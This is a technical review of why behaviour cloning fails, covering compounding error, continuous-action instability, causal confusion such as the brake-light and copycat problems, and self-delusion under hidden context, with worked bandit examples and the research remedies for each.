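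Between these is what Spencer and colleagues call the Goldilocks regime. An exact copy is impossible, but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the imitator and the expert are in any given situation. Behaviour cloning then adds a cost of at most

min(TCuε, T²ε)

Suppose the expert spends 1% of the time near the kerb and the imitator 10%, and that this ratio is no larger in any other situation. Then C is 10. If u is 1, an error of 1% over 100 steps adds at most 10 to the cost, compared with 100 under the quadratic bound. Spencer and colleagues also propose methods that remove the factor C without further input from the expert. They run the imitator in a simulator to find out where it goes, and adjust its training on the old demonstrations accordingly.

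"Feedback in Imitation Learning: The Three Regimes of Covariate Shift" found that plain behaviour cloning performs very well on several popular benchmarks, which the paper places in the easy regime. Success on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle compounding error. The paper also argues that some failures others have blamed on causal confusion come from covariate shift.

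### Counting bad episodes instead of bad steps

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, in the easy regime, finite data often does not make error grow with the square of episode length, as it had seemed to. They study training with the logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the imitator gave to the expert's action. Minimising the sum of this loss over whole episodes finds the policy under which the recorded episodes were most probable.

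Let n be the number of demonstrations, R the largest possible total reward and |Π| the number of candidate policies. If the expert is deterministic and is one of the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The usual analysis has an extra factor of T. If each step can earn up to 1, so that R = T, the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than the usual T².

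This does not contradict the quadratic bound, which starts from the error per step. Suppose 1% of recorded steps are wrong, episodes last 100 steps, and slips are never undone. If every episode has exactly one wrong step, every rollout will slip, and the expected number of wrong steps per rollout is about 50. If one episode in a hundred is wrong throughout and the rest are flawless, only 1% of rollouts will slip, and the expected number is 1. Ross and Bagnell have to allow for the first case because the average error per step is the same in both.

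Foster and colleagues instead put an upper bound on the chance that the imitator disagrees with the expert at any point in an episode. With a deterministic expert, this chance is the same whether the expert or the imitator is in control, because the two episodes are identical until the first disagreement. Recordings of the expert can therefore be used to estimate how often the imitator will leave the expert's path, but they cannot show what happens afterwards. When the imitator has a small set of possible actions, this suggests counting the held-out demonstrations on which it makes at least one error, as well as measuring its average error per step.

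The result requires, among other conditions, that the imitator use the same policy, or at least the same learned parameters, at every step. If it learns a separate policy for each step, log |Π| grows with T and the extra factor returns. An expert who acts partly at random is also harder to copy, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of T.

Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on their bound for every problem, except by constant factors, even when it can query an expert and each mistake lowers the total reward by at most 1. DAgger could still do well in the racing game because their bound assumes that the expert is among the candidate policies. That assumption almost certainly failed there, since the candidates were linear functions of a small image, which are too simple to reproduce a human's steering. Foster and colleagues accept that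 asking the expert can help in practice, and consider the usual theoretical assumptions too coarse to explain when.

### Why continuous actions are harder

A steering wheel can be turned to any angle in a continuous range, unlike a game controller with a few buttons. An imitator might always be within a tenth of a degree of the expert's angle without ever matching it exactly, so if any difference counts as a slip, it slips at every step.

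*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that continuous actions undermine the guarantees of both Ross and Bagnell and Foster and colleagues. It gives a simple class of functions that a learner can estimate to within about 1/n from n examples, while the chance of an exact match stays at zero. The imitator's performance then depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow as it acts.

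An imitator's small errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where the effect of a disturbance dies away by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two such systems. In both, the expert keeps a certain sideways deviation at exactly zero, so the recordings never show that deviation and look the same for both systems.

Suppose that the imitator copies the recorded behaviour perfectly and then drifts sideways by a small amount x. With one choice of the constants in their construction, the deviation at the next step is

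- (1.4 + k)x in world 1
- (−0.9 + k)x in world 2

where k is the strength of the imitator's response to the deviation. The expert would use k = −1.4 in world 1 and k = 0.9 in world 2, removing the deviation in a single step. The imitator has to pick k without knowing which world it is in. Deviations shrink in world 1 only if k is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in world 2 only if k is between −0.1 and 1.9. No value does both. The best compromise, k = −0.25, makes the deviation 15% larger at every step in either world, so one millimetre becomes more than a metre within 50 steps.

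Like the two trays, these two causal models produce the same recordings, but actions have different consequences in each. A policy that did nothing would be stable in both, but would have a large held-out error because it ignored what the expert did. In a simulation of a hard system of this type, Simchowitz and colleagues found that doing nothing produced larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

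Their main theorem covers imitators that respond smoothly to the current state, with no memory and at most a fixed amount of random noise. On some stable problems, the imitator's extra loss in a rollout of T steps is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times the best achievable training error, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If the system may be unstable, the factor can be 2ᵀ, and no method of learning from ordinary expert demonstrations avoids it.

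Spencer and colleagues' easy regime is consistent with this result because they assume unlimited data, which brings the error to zero, and an exponential factor times zero is still zero. With finite data and continuous actions, some error remains, and the exponential factor multiplies it.

But these are worst cases, and errors grow more slowly in many real tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the imitator and the system are stable together, rollout error is at most a fixed multiple of training error, however long the task. Foster and colleagues found that error did not grow with the length of the task when they cloned a simulated two-legged walker, which has continuous actions. The exponential theorem also applies to offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings and a reward, if the resulting policy is of the simple type. Yet Guillen-Perez used offline reinforcement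 learning to train a driver that succeeded 3.2 times as often as the best cloned driver. The reward gave this driver information about consequences that the cloned drivers lacked, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of compounding error.

### Acting in chunks and adding noise

Many robot imitators predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry out several of them before looking again. ACT, one of the imitators on Cowling's arm, does this. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that long enough chunks prevent exponential error growth if the system is stable without feedback.

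During a chunk, the imitator does not respond to its own deviations, so it cannot amplify them, and the system's natural stability has time to shrink them. In the two-worlds example, the problem arose because the imitator responded to a deviation at every step with the wrong k. Robot arms often have this stability because a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards whatever position the imitator commands. But the imitator also cannot respond to anything else that happens during the chunk, such as somebody moving the ball.

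Chunks offer no such guarantee when the system is unstable. For such systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to some of the expert's actions as they are carried out during the demonstrations. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, so the recordings show how the expert corrects it. In the two-worlds example, a single sideways push would reveal which k the expert uses.

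Unlike DAgger, adding noise doesn't require the expert to judge the imitator's mistakes round after round. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, enough noise improved cloning about as much as more elaborate methods that use repeated rounds. On a simulated humanoid, plain noise was more reliable than DAgger, which sometimes suffered because its early imitators performed so badly that the situations they reached were of little use. Such large gains suggest that standard benchmarks are not always as easy as Spencer and colleagues found, at least with limited data.

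Noise could also make held-out error more informative. If some held-out demonstrations include pushes and corrections, an imitator that has never learned to recover will have a higher error on them. But the pushes would be random, while an imitator's mistakes tend to be systematic, so a low error on these demonstrations would not guarantee that it can recover from its own mistakes.

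## How can an imitator mistake an effect of the expert's action for its cause?

An imitator can also fail through a form of causal confusion, in which it responds to the wrong feature of a situation. If part of its input results from what the expert has just done, that part usually predicts the expert's next action, so relying on it lowers the training error. Once the imitator is in control, the same input reflects the imitator's own actions and no longer predicts what the expert would do.

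### The brake light

De Haan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary cloned drivers. The first sees the road through the windscreen and also sees the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second sees the same view with the dashboard covered. Both have low training error, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake only when the light is on.

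The causal graph for two successive video frames, t−1 and t, looks like this:

```
pedestrian (t−1) ──→ brake (t−1) ──→ light (t)
       │
       └──→ pedestrian (t) ──→ brake (t)
```

A pedestrian in the road makes the expert brake, and braking turns on the brake light by the next frame. The pedestrian is usually still there in that frame, so the expert is still braking. The light and the braking occur together because the pedestrian's presence one frame earlier led to both, not because the light makes the expert brake.

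Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the expert brakes once, for 50 frames in a row. The brake light turns on one frame after the braking starts and turns off one frame after it ends. An imitator that brakes exactly when the light is on is wrong on two frames, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so its error is 0.2%. An imitator that looks for pedestrians but misjudges 1% of frames has five times as much error, so we would reject it if we chose by held-out error.

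When the light-following imitator drives, its own rule adds an arrow from the light to the brake:

brake (t−1) → light (t) → brake (t)

If the brake is off at the start, the light stays off and the car never brakes for anyone. If the brake is on at the start, the car never moves off. The imitator that looks for pedestrians will almost always brake within a frame or two of one appearing.

The do-operator expresses the difference. Pick a frame of the recording at random:

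| | Probability that the expert brakes |
|---|---|
| On seeing the light on | 98% |
| On seeing the light off | 0.1% |
| If somebody sets the light to on | 5% |
| If somebody sets the light to off | 5% |

The expert ignores the light, so if somebody turns it on or off, the expert still brakes at the overall rate of 50 frames in 1,000. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that if an imitator's actions match the expert's no matter how somebody sets the inputs, the imitator must rely on the same causes as the expert.

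### More information, worse performance

To test this, de Haan and colleagues gave some imitators an input that works like the brake light. They used MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained the imitators in pairs, with the same design and the same demonstrations from programs that had already learned the task. One imitator in each pair also saw the previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol in a corner of the game screen. The other saw random noise in place of the number, or the game screen without the symbol.

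All the imitators had close to zero error on held-out demonstrations. Those that weren't given the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that were given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the imitator that was given the previous action had a lower held-out loss than the one that wasn't, but scored worse when it played.

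The extra input in these experiments is artificial, but de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in a driving study by Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*. The imitators in that study learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the expert. Two of the imitators received an overhead view of the traffic, and one of these also received its own car's recent positions.

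| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance between interventions | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

An intervention means the game's own driver took over because the car had got stuck or stopped for 30 seconds. The study calls the held-out loss "perplexity", but its description matches the logarithmic loss that Foster and colleagues analyze.

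The imitator with history predicted the expert better than the one without it, but drove about half as far between interventions. It also had more interventions and collisions, though the ranges for those counts overlap. A car's recent positions reveal its speed and therefore its recent actions, so the imitator could have used them as it would a brake light. The comparison shows that the history made its driving worse, but not that the imitator used the history in this way.

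A more direct test is to change the suspicious input and see whether the imitator still plays well. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports a test in Pong that hid the score shown on the screen. An imitator trained on ordinary screens played badly when the score was hidden. An imitator trained with the score hidden could also play on ordinary screens, so the score was not needed to choose good actions.

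On recordings from MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues tried the kind of statistical test that standard causal-discovery methods use, and it could not pick out the misleading input. The test measures whether an input carries information about the expert's action when the previous state and action are already known. Taken alone, the two true causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the action, and the misleading input carried 0.65. Given the previous state and action, all three carried less than 0.03 bits, so by this test none of them would count as a cause. The test fails because the car's previous state and action completely determine its current position and speed, so these add no new information even though the expert is responding to them.

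### Finding the causes by acting

De Haan and colleagues therefore use interventions to find which inputs cause the expert's action. Each of an imitator's n inputs may or may not be a cause, which gives 2ⁿ candidate graphs. Training a separate policy for each graph would be impractical, so they train a single network to represent all the policies.

1. During training, the method blanks out a random subset of the inputs for each example and tells the network which ones are missing. The network can then act as a different policy for each subset.
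2. After training, the method picks a subset, runs the corresponding policy for an episode and records the total reward.
3. A linear regression estimates how much each input contributes to the reward, and the method favours inputs with high estimates when it picks the next subset.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3, it keeps the subset with the highest estimated reward.

Thirty inputs have over a billion subsets, but the regression needs only one weight per input and a constant. Another version of the method queries the expert instead of using rewards. It collects the situations where the candidate policies disagree most, asks the expert what to do in them, and favours subsets whose policies agree with the answers.

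After tens of episodes on MountainCar and Hopper, the reward version performed nearly as well as an imitator without the misleading input. GAIL, a rival method, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. It lets the imitator practise in the environment and trains it until a classifier can't reliably distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. In Pong, the selected inputs captured the ball and paddles but not the symbol for the previous action.

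Querying the expert helped on MountainCar and Hopper, and required far fewer queries than DAgger, but it did not help on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think it did not help there because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward, even in situations the imitators reached themselves.

The method's main drawback is that somebody has to let bad candidates act or keep an expert available. A few dozen episodes are easy to run in a game, but on a real road they would be dangerous, because some candidates would wait for the brake light to come on before braking. The method also works best when each input represents a separate feature of the scene. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that every number mixed causes with the misleading input, the average reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.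 For the Atari games, they first had to compress each image to 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered performance somewhat even without the misleading symbol.

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* proposes a method that needs no interaction with the environment. It groups the parts of an image that look like the same kind of object and hides random groups during training, so the imitator can't depend too heavily on any one of them. This can reduce reliance on a misleading object, but it doesn't identify which object is misleading. Across 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen, the average score was 105.6% of a human player's, compared with 73.2% for ordinary cloning. The medians were closer, at 51.2% and 44.1%. De Haan and colleagues' method averaged only 71.7% without interaction with the environment, so most of its benefit seems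 to come from the search rather than from blanking out inputs in training.

Practice in the environment does not always solve the problem either. De Haan and colleagues found that GAIL learned roughly as well with the misleading input as without it. But in *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (Qi, Abbeel and Grover, 2022), GAIL's average return on Hopper was 3,506 in the ordinary task and only 579 when the input included the previous action. Using GAIL's learned reward to plan ahead raised the return with that input to 1,717, though results varied very widely between runs.

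### The same search on a newer robot imitator

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds the search over subsets to ACT, one of the imitator families that Cowling tested. The new version, Causal-ACT, blanks out parts of the network's internal description of the image. A simulated two-armed robot had to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six other cubes lay in fixed positions during training, and the researchers removed them for the test.

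| | Touched the cube | Lifted it | Passed it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, cubes removed | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Causal-ACT, cubes removed | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| ACT, cubes present | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Causal-ACT, cubes present | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The paper's text gives Causal-ACT's success rate without the extra cubes as 0.88, but its tables list 0.82 for the complete task and 0.88 for touching the cube. Both are large improvements on 0.23. A random subset reached 0.48, so the search accounts for only part of the gain. Training ordinary ACT on scenes with varying numbers, positions and colours of extra cubes worked better, at 0.91, but required new demonstrations.

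This experiment is weak evidence about the brake-light problem. The extra cubes did not move or change colour, so their presence could not help predict which action the expert would take at a given moment. They also weren't an effect of the expert's actions. ACT may have failed because the image looked unfamiliar without them. Causal-ACT's result is better evidence that selecting parts of the input can help an imitator cope with a changed scene.

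### Repeating the last action

Even without a dashboard light, an imitator can often work out the expert's last action from two successive camera frames, because they show how the car is moving. It can then learn to repeat that action, a failure that Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the imitator can infer past actions from its input. If the expert waits at a red light and then drives off, a policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only at the moment the car should start, but when that policy controls the car, the car never starts.

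Wen and colleagues tested whether imitators copy their previous actions in six simulated robot tasks. They trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, which should be easier for an imitator that copies than for the expert. It was easier in all six tasks, and on Hopper the prediction error was eight times smaller for the imitator. A two-legged walker fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement instead of bending. In another task, some imitators never moved from rest, much like Cowling's robot arm.

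Removing the history can also remove information the imitator needs. The imitators in these tasks could see the positions of their joints but not their speeds, and in five of the six tasks, those that saw two frames did better than those that saw only one. To keep the useful information while discouraging the imitator from copying the previous action, Wen and colleagues trained a second network to recover that action from the imitator's internal description of the situation, and trained the imitator to make this difficult. They also gave the second network the correct next action, so that training would not push the imitator to discard information shared by the previous and next actions.

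On Hopper, this change raised the held-out error to about ten times that of ordinary cloning, but more than doubled the average reward, from 293 to 683. The full method, which also limits how much information the imitator can use, reached 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. The method requires no further interaction with the environment, but its user has to know in advance that the previous action is the problem. Wen and colleagues report that the improvement was not yet significant with image inputs.

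Codevilla, López and colleagues found a similar failure in a driving simulator and called it the inertia problem (*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, 2019). Their imitator received one image and the car's current speed. In the demonstrations, a stopped car nearly always stayed stopped in the next frame, so low speed predicted not pressing the accelerator. The imitator therefore stopped too often and had trouble starting again.

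More demonstrations made this worse. When Codevilla and colleagues trained imitators on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, those trained on more data failed a larger share of episodes because the car stayed still. The imitators trained on 10 hours did best in most conditions. The researchers think the extra hours contained too much ordinary driving and too few unusual situations.

They also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encouraged it to use visible clues such as traffic lights and free space. This reduced the problem, although some cars still failed to start. In an unfamiliar town with new weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but hardly changed in regular traffic (54% to 56%).

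### Do newer imitators still copy?

In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the copying test on newer robot imitators. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous one, then divided its error on the expert's episodes by its error on the imitator's. A ratio above 1 means the imitator's actions are more predictable than the expert's, as they would be if the imitator copied its previous action.

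On three simulated manipulation tasks, imitators that predict a single best action had ratios above 1, meaning their actions depended on the past more than the expert's did. Diffusion policies had ratios between about a hundredth and a tenth, so their actions depended on the past much less than the expert's did, even though they received a long history.

An imitator can also fail because it depends too little on the past. If the expert sometimes passes an object on the left and sometimes on the right, the imitator has to keep to the side it has already chosen. One of Torne and colleagues' tasks required a robot to pick up a block, move it and return it to its exact starting position, which is impossible without remembering that position.

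Their remedy, past-token prediction, trains the policy to output its past actions along with its future ones, so it has to retain information about the past actions. Wen and colleagues' method for copycats removes some of that information. Past-token prediction brought the diffusion policies' ratios close to the expert's, and average success across the study's simulated and real tasks was about three times as high as for long-history policies without it. While acting, the policy can also generate several possible plans and choose the one whose reconstructed past actions best match those it took.

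So not all imitators that see history copy their past actions. The ratio is also a limited diagnosis, because it measures how well one action predicts the next in a rollout, and random jitter would lower it whatever information the policy used. Changing the past actions in the input while keeping everything else the same would test their influence directly. The failure can also start without a high ratio. The untrimmed Diffusion Policy on Cowling's arm could learn to stay still from the rest pose alone, without any memory of its last action.

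### Is this just covariate shift?

Spencer and colleagues argue that causality is the wrong explanation for most of these failures. In the brake-light graph, the imitator's input includes both the pedestrian and the light, so there is no hidden confounder. A perfect predictor would ignore the light, because it adds nothing once the pedestrian is visible. The first recorded frame of braking shows this, because the pedestrian is in the road while the light is still off. With unlimited data, a flexible enough policy and recordings that cover every combination of inputs, behaviour cloning would learn the correct rule.

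On this view, the imitator uses the light because its data are limited or its policy is too simple. Its few errors fall on the rare frames where the expert starts or stops braking. When it drives, one mistaken press of the brake turns on the light, which leads to more braking and takes the car into situations that are rare in the recordings. The correct response to each situation has not changed, so this is covariate shift.

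Spencer and colleagues are right about the graph as drawn, but their argument depends on the recordings containing every combination of inputs. If the light came on in the same frame as the brake, no frame would show the expert braking with the light off. An imitator that followed the light would then make no errors on the recordings, and more recordings of the same kind could not reveal its mistake. De Haan and colleagues' results fit both possibilities, since extra demonstrations eventually solved the problem in some tasks but not in others. The inertia problem is also ambiguous, because the extra hours of driving may have included very few of the moments that would have corrected the imitator.

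The causal explanation is still useful even if we classify the failure as covariate shift. It identifies the inputs to suspect, which are those the imitator's own actions will change. It also explains why removing information can improve performance. We would have little reason to expect this from compounding error alone. In the Grand Theft Auto study, the imitator without history drove farther than the one with history, even though the researchers had added noise to the expert's driving so that the recordings would include recoveries.

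The two explanations suggest different remedies, either searching for the right inputs or using Spencer and colleagues' correction with a simulator. But both remedies use information about what happens when the imitator acts.

Spencer and colleagues accept the causal explanation when the expert responds to something the imitator can't see, because the imitator may then perform badly even with unlimited data. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats this as separate from causal confusion, where the imitator can see the misleading inputs.

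## What goes wrong when the expert knew something the imitator cannot see?

Drivers who have heard a forecast of ice slow down even where they cannot see any. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce a third way an imitator can fail. The ice is hidden context for a cloned driver that never receives the forecast, and it is a confounder because it affects both how the expert drives and how the car responds.

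An imitator can try to infer the hidden context from the episode so far. In the recordings, the expert's behaviour is a good clue, since a driver who is going fast has probably heard that the roads are clear. Once the imitator is driving, its own speed gives no such information, but a policy trained on the recordings still treats it as evidence that there is no ice. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. Swamy and colleagues call it latching when it leads the imitator to repeat an action.

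### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues isolate the mistake in a one-move game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

A model that fits these recordings predicts that the expert will open each box with probability 1/2. Given the box the expert opens, it predicts a prize with certainty. Both predictions are correct while the expert is choosing.

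Now suppose the model chooses, by drawing a box at random from its own probabilities. If it processes its choice in the same way as the expert's, it again predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it drew. But the draw used no information about the boxes, so the true chance of a prize is 1/2:

- P(prize | a) = 1
- P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2

As with the two trays, the answer depends on the causal graph. If opening a box put the prize inside, being certain that the prize was there would be correct.

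### The term that differs

Let u be the hidden context, a the action and o what the imitator observes afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the updated probability of each possible u. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need to be divided by their total.

- Conditioning on the action: P(u | a, o) ∝ P(u) × P(a | u) × P(o | u, a)
- Intervening: P(u | do(a), o) ∝ P(u) × P(o | u, a)

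The only difference is P(a | u), the probability that the expert would choose this action if the context were u. It belongs in the calculation if the expert acted, because the expert's choice depended on u. If the imitator acted, its choice did not depend on u, so the action gives no information about u, although its result does.

The conditional policy averages the expert's action probabilities over the possible contexts, weighting each context by the first posterior. Given enough data, behaviour cloning with access to the history learns this policy. The interventional policy uses the second posterior instead. One way to run it, known as Thompson sampling, is to draw a guess at u from the current beliefs, act as the expert would if the guess were true, and update the beliefs from the result alone.

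### Five arms by hand

The error builds up in a longer game, such as a multi-armed bandit, which is a set of slot-machine arms that pay at different rates. Ortega and colleagues' version has five arms. The best one pays with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best, but pulls it only 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. The imitator sees the pulls and payments but is never told which arm is best.

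At the start, each arm has a probability of 0.20 of being the best. Suppose that the imitator pulls one at random and it pays nothing. Under conditioning, the calculation is

- this arm is best: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.030
- a particular other arm is best: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015

There are four other arms, so the new probability for the arm it pulled is 0.030 / (0.030 + 4 × 0.015) = 0.33. The imitator's belief in the arm went up even though the arm lost. Under intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 disappear, which leaves 0.05 for this arm and 0.15 for each of the others, so the new probability is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 0.08.

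| Probability that the arm is best | Conditioning | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After one pull that pays nothing | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| After one pull that pays | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| After five pulls in a row that pay nothing | 0.89 | 0.001 |

If the expert had made that first losing pull, 0.33 would have been correct, so held-out error cannot expose the fault. After losing on an arm, the expert pulls it again with probability 0.33 × 0.6 + 0.67 × 0.1 = 0.27. The conditional policy predicts 0.27, and the interventional policy predicts 0.14. On demonstrations, no policy that sees the same history can have a lower expected logarithmic loss than the conditional policy. Selecting by held-out error would therefore favor the conditional policy, even though, when deployed, it treats its own pulls as evidence of what the expert knew.

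Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 pulls for each policy, with arm 1 as the best arm. In one run, the conditional policy pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although that arm gave a reward only five times. It settled on arm 2 in another run and happened to settle on arm 1 in the third. The interventional policy tried several arms in all three of its runs, then pulled arm 1 at least four times in the last five rounds of each.

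These runs use the exact formulas, so they don't show whether a trained network would behave the same way. Vuorio and colleagues checked by cloning the expert with a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps in the episode. They generated new demonstrations for every training update, so the network could not fail for lack of data. The network's choices closely matched the conditional policy's, both on the expert's episodes and on its own, and it did much worse than the expert when it had to act.

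### Why a small change can decide the outcome

Swamy and colleagues studied a similar bandit with five arms. After each pull, the imitator learns whether the arm was the right one, but with some probability this feedback is false. They varied that probability and the expert's error rate, ran each combination for 2,000 steps, and averaged over 100 trials. They compared two imitators, again calculated exactly, that differed only in whether they counted their own past actions as evidence.

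The imitator that ignored its own actions matched the expert in every case where the feedback carried any information. With the other imitator, a slight change in either probability could turn success into complete failure. In one failing case, it chose an arm at random and kept pulling it despite 2,000 steps of mostly negative feedback, so it was right in only about one episode in five.

The arithmetic of the first bandit may explain why the change is so sharp. The expert is six times more likely to pull an arm if it is the best one than if it is not, so under conditioning each pull multiplies the odds that this arm is the best, rather than any particular other arm, by 6. A loss divides these odds by 3, so a losing pull still doubles them.

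Suppose the imitator has become almost certain that a wrong arm is the best one. It will pull this arm 60% of the time and the truly best arm 10% of the time. Over many rounds, the log-odds between those two arms shift on average toward the wrong one whenever the expert's odds (here 6 to 1) are greater than the odds given by a payment (here 3 to 1). With payment rates of 85% and 15%, the payment odds are 5.7 to 1 and the false belief can last indefinitely. With 87% and 13%, they are 6.7 to 1 and the false belief eventually collapses. Swamy and colleagues added extra random pulls, so their boundary may not be exactly where the two odds are equal.

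The same comparison explains why a less accurate expert can be safer to clone. Swamy and colleagues found that as the expert made more mistakes, the self-deluding imitator could cope with a wider range of feedback noise, because its own pulls were then weaker evidence. They link this to Spencer and colleagues' condition for successful cloning, since an expert who errs more often also visits more of the situations the imitator gets into. When Vuorio and colleagues varied the randomness of both the expert and the payments, the conditional policy matched the expert only where the expert was more random than the payments.

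### Training on the imitator's own actions

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is counterfactual teaching. It requires an expert who can answer questions during training, and each episode goes as follows.

1. Chance sets the hidden context, and the expert learns what it is but the imitator does not.
2. The imitator assigns a probability to each action it thinks the expert might take, and draws its own action from these probabilities.
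3. The expert states what they would have done. Training then raises the probability the imitator gave to that answer.
4. The world responds to the imitator's action. This action and the response join the history, while the expert's answer is thrown away.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the episode ends.

The teaching is counterfactual because the expert names an action that nobody carried out. The imitator needs no causal graph and no special treatment of its own actions. It chose every past action in these histories without knowing the context, so those actions give no evidence about the context beyond what the observations already show. Through ordinary training to predict the expert's answer, the imitator therefore learns not to use its past actions as evidence about the context, and with enough capacity and training it learns the interventional policy.

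The procedure is close to DAgger, but DAgger was designed to handle unfamiliar situations, and an imitator that already predicted the expert perfectly would gain little from it. Ortega and colleagues argue that when some of the context is hidden from the imitator, the expert's answers remain necessary however flexible the imitator is and however many demonstrations it has, because the best possible predictor of the demonstrations is the wrong policy.

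*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) recommends training the model first on recordings of the expert, because learning the structure of the task takes a lot of data. A shorter period of training on the correct distribution can then remove the delusion.

Swamy and colleagues compared cloning with DAgger on two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. For HalfCheetah, the expert knew the target, and the imitator saw only whether it was running too fast or too slow. For Ant, the imitator could not see the target for the first 200 steps. One version of each imitator saw only the current moment, and another saw the last five steps.

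History made the cloned policies worse on average, even though it gave them a better chance of working out the target. DAgger's imitators showed no such sharp decline, and late in the episode those with history predicted the expert's actions better than those without. These results fit self-delusion, but compounding error could also explain them, because DAgger collected nine further rounds of episodes with the expert's corrections, which would have helped with unfamiliar situations even if nothing had been hidden.

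They also prove that on-policy training can eventually match the expert's average reward, provided that the history eventually reveals everything that matters about the context and some policy of the chosen type can use that information. For methods like DAgger, the expert must also be able to recover from any mistake with limited loss of reward. Methods such as GAIL have a similar guarantee. Because the average is taken over an endless episode, early mistakes don't affect it. The guarantee therefore suits a bandit problem, but it is of little use to a driver who learns that the road is icy by skidding.

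For cloning, the corresponding bound adds up errors over the whole episode. Swamy and colleagues use the example of a walker on a cliff to show that this bound can be tight. The walker steps off at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), so the error rate falls towards zero, but the chance of still being on the cliff after 99 steps is 1%. Nothing is hidden from the imitator in this example, so it demonstrates compounding error but adds no evidence about self-delusion.

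### Can recordings alone be enough?

Ortega and colleagues describe learning the interventional policy from demonstrations alone as an open problem. Suppose a recording shows the expert opening box 1 and finding the prize, but the imitator in training opens box 2. We cannot continue the episode from that recording, because it does not show what was in box 2. We could switch to a recording in which the expert opened box 2, but the prize was there in every one of those. No recording contains a frog, so the imitator would learn from episodes pieced together this way that it always wins. More demonstrations would not help, since they all come from an expert who knew where to look.

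Ruan and colleagues proved that exact imitation under hidden confounding is impossible without additional assumptions, as cited in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025). One such assumption is that the causal graph is known, and for that case Zhang and colleagues give criteria that determine when imitation is possible.

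Vuorio and colleagues assume instead that the hidden context stays fixed throughout each episode and that the expert takes every action in every situation infinitely often. They prove that, under these assumptions, infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length are enough on their own to determine the interventional policy.

The proof works because the context is fixed within each episode, so it cannot make actions and results vary together there. We could therefore measure how often each arm pays in one very long recording of the bandit, and separately how often the expert pulls it. When the imitator acts, it compares its own results with the payment rates in each recording, gives more weight to the recordings that fit, and acts as the expert did in those. The comparison leaves out how often the expert pulled each arm, so the imitator's own pulls never count as evidence.

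The theorem is consistent with the statement by Ortega and colleagues that the general case needs assumptions about the confounder. The practical question is how often such strong assumptions hold even roughly. They fit the bandit example, where a careless expert tries every arm, but fail in the prize and frog examples, where each episode has one move and the expert never opens the wrong box. They would also fail for careful drivers, who do not show what happens at high speed on ice.

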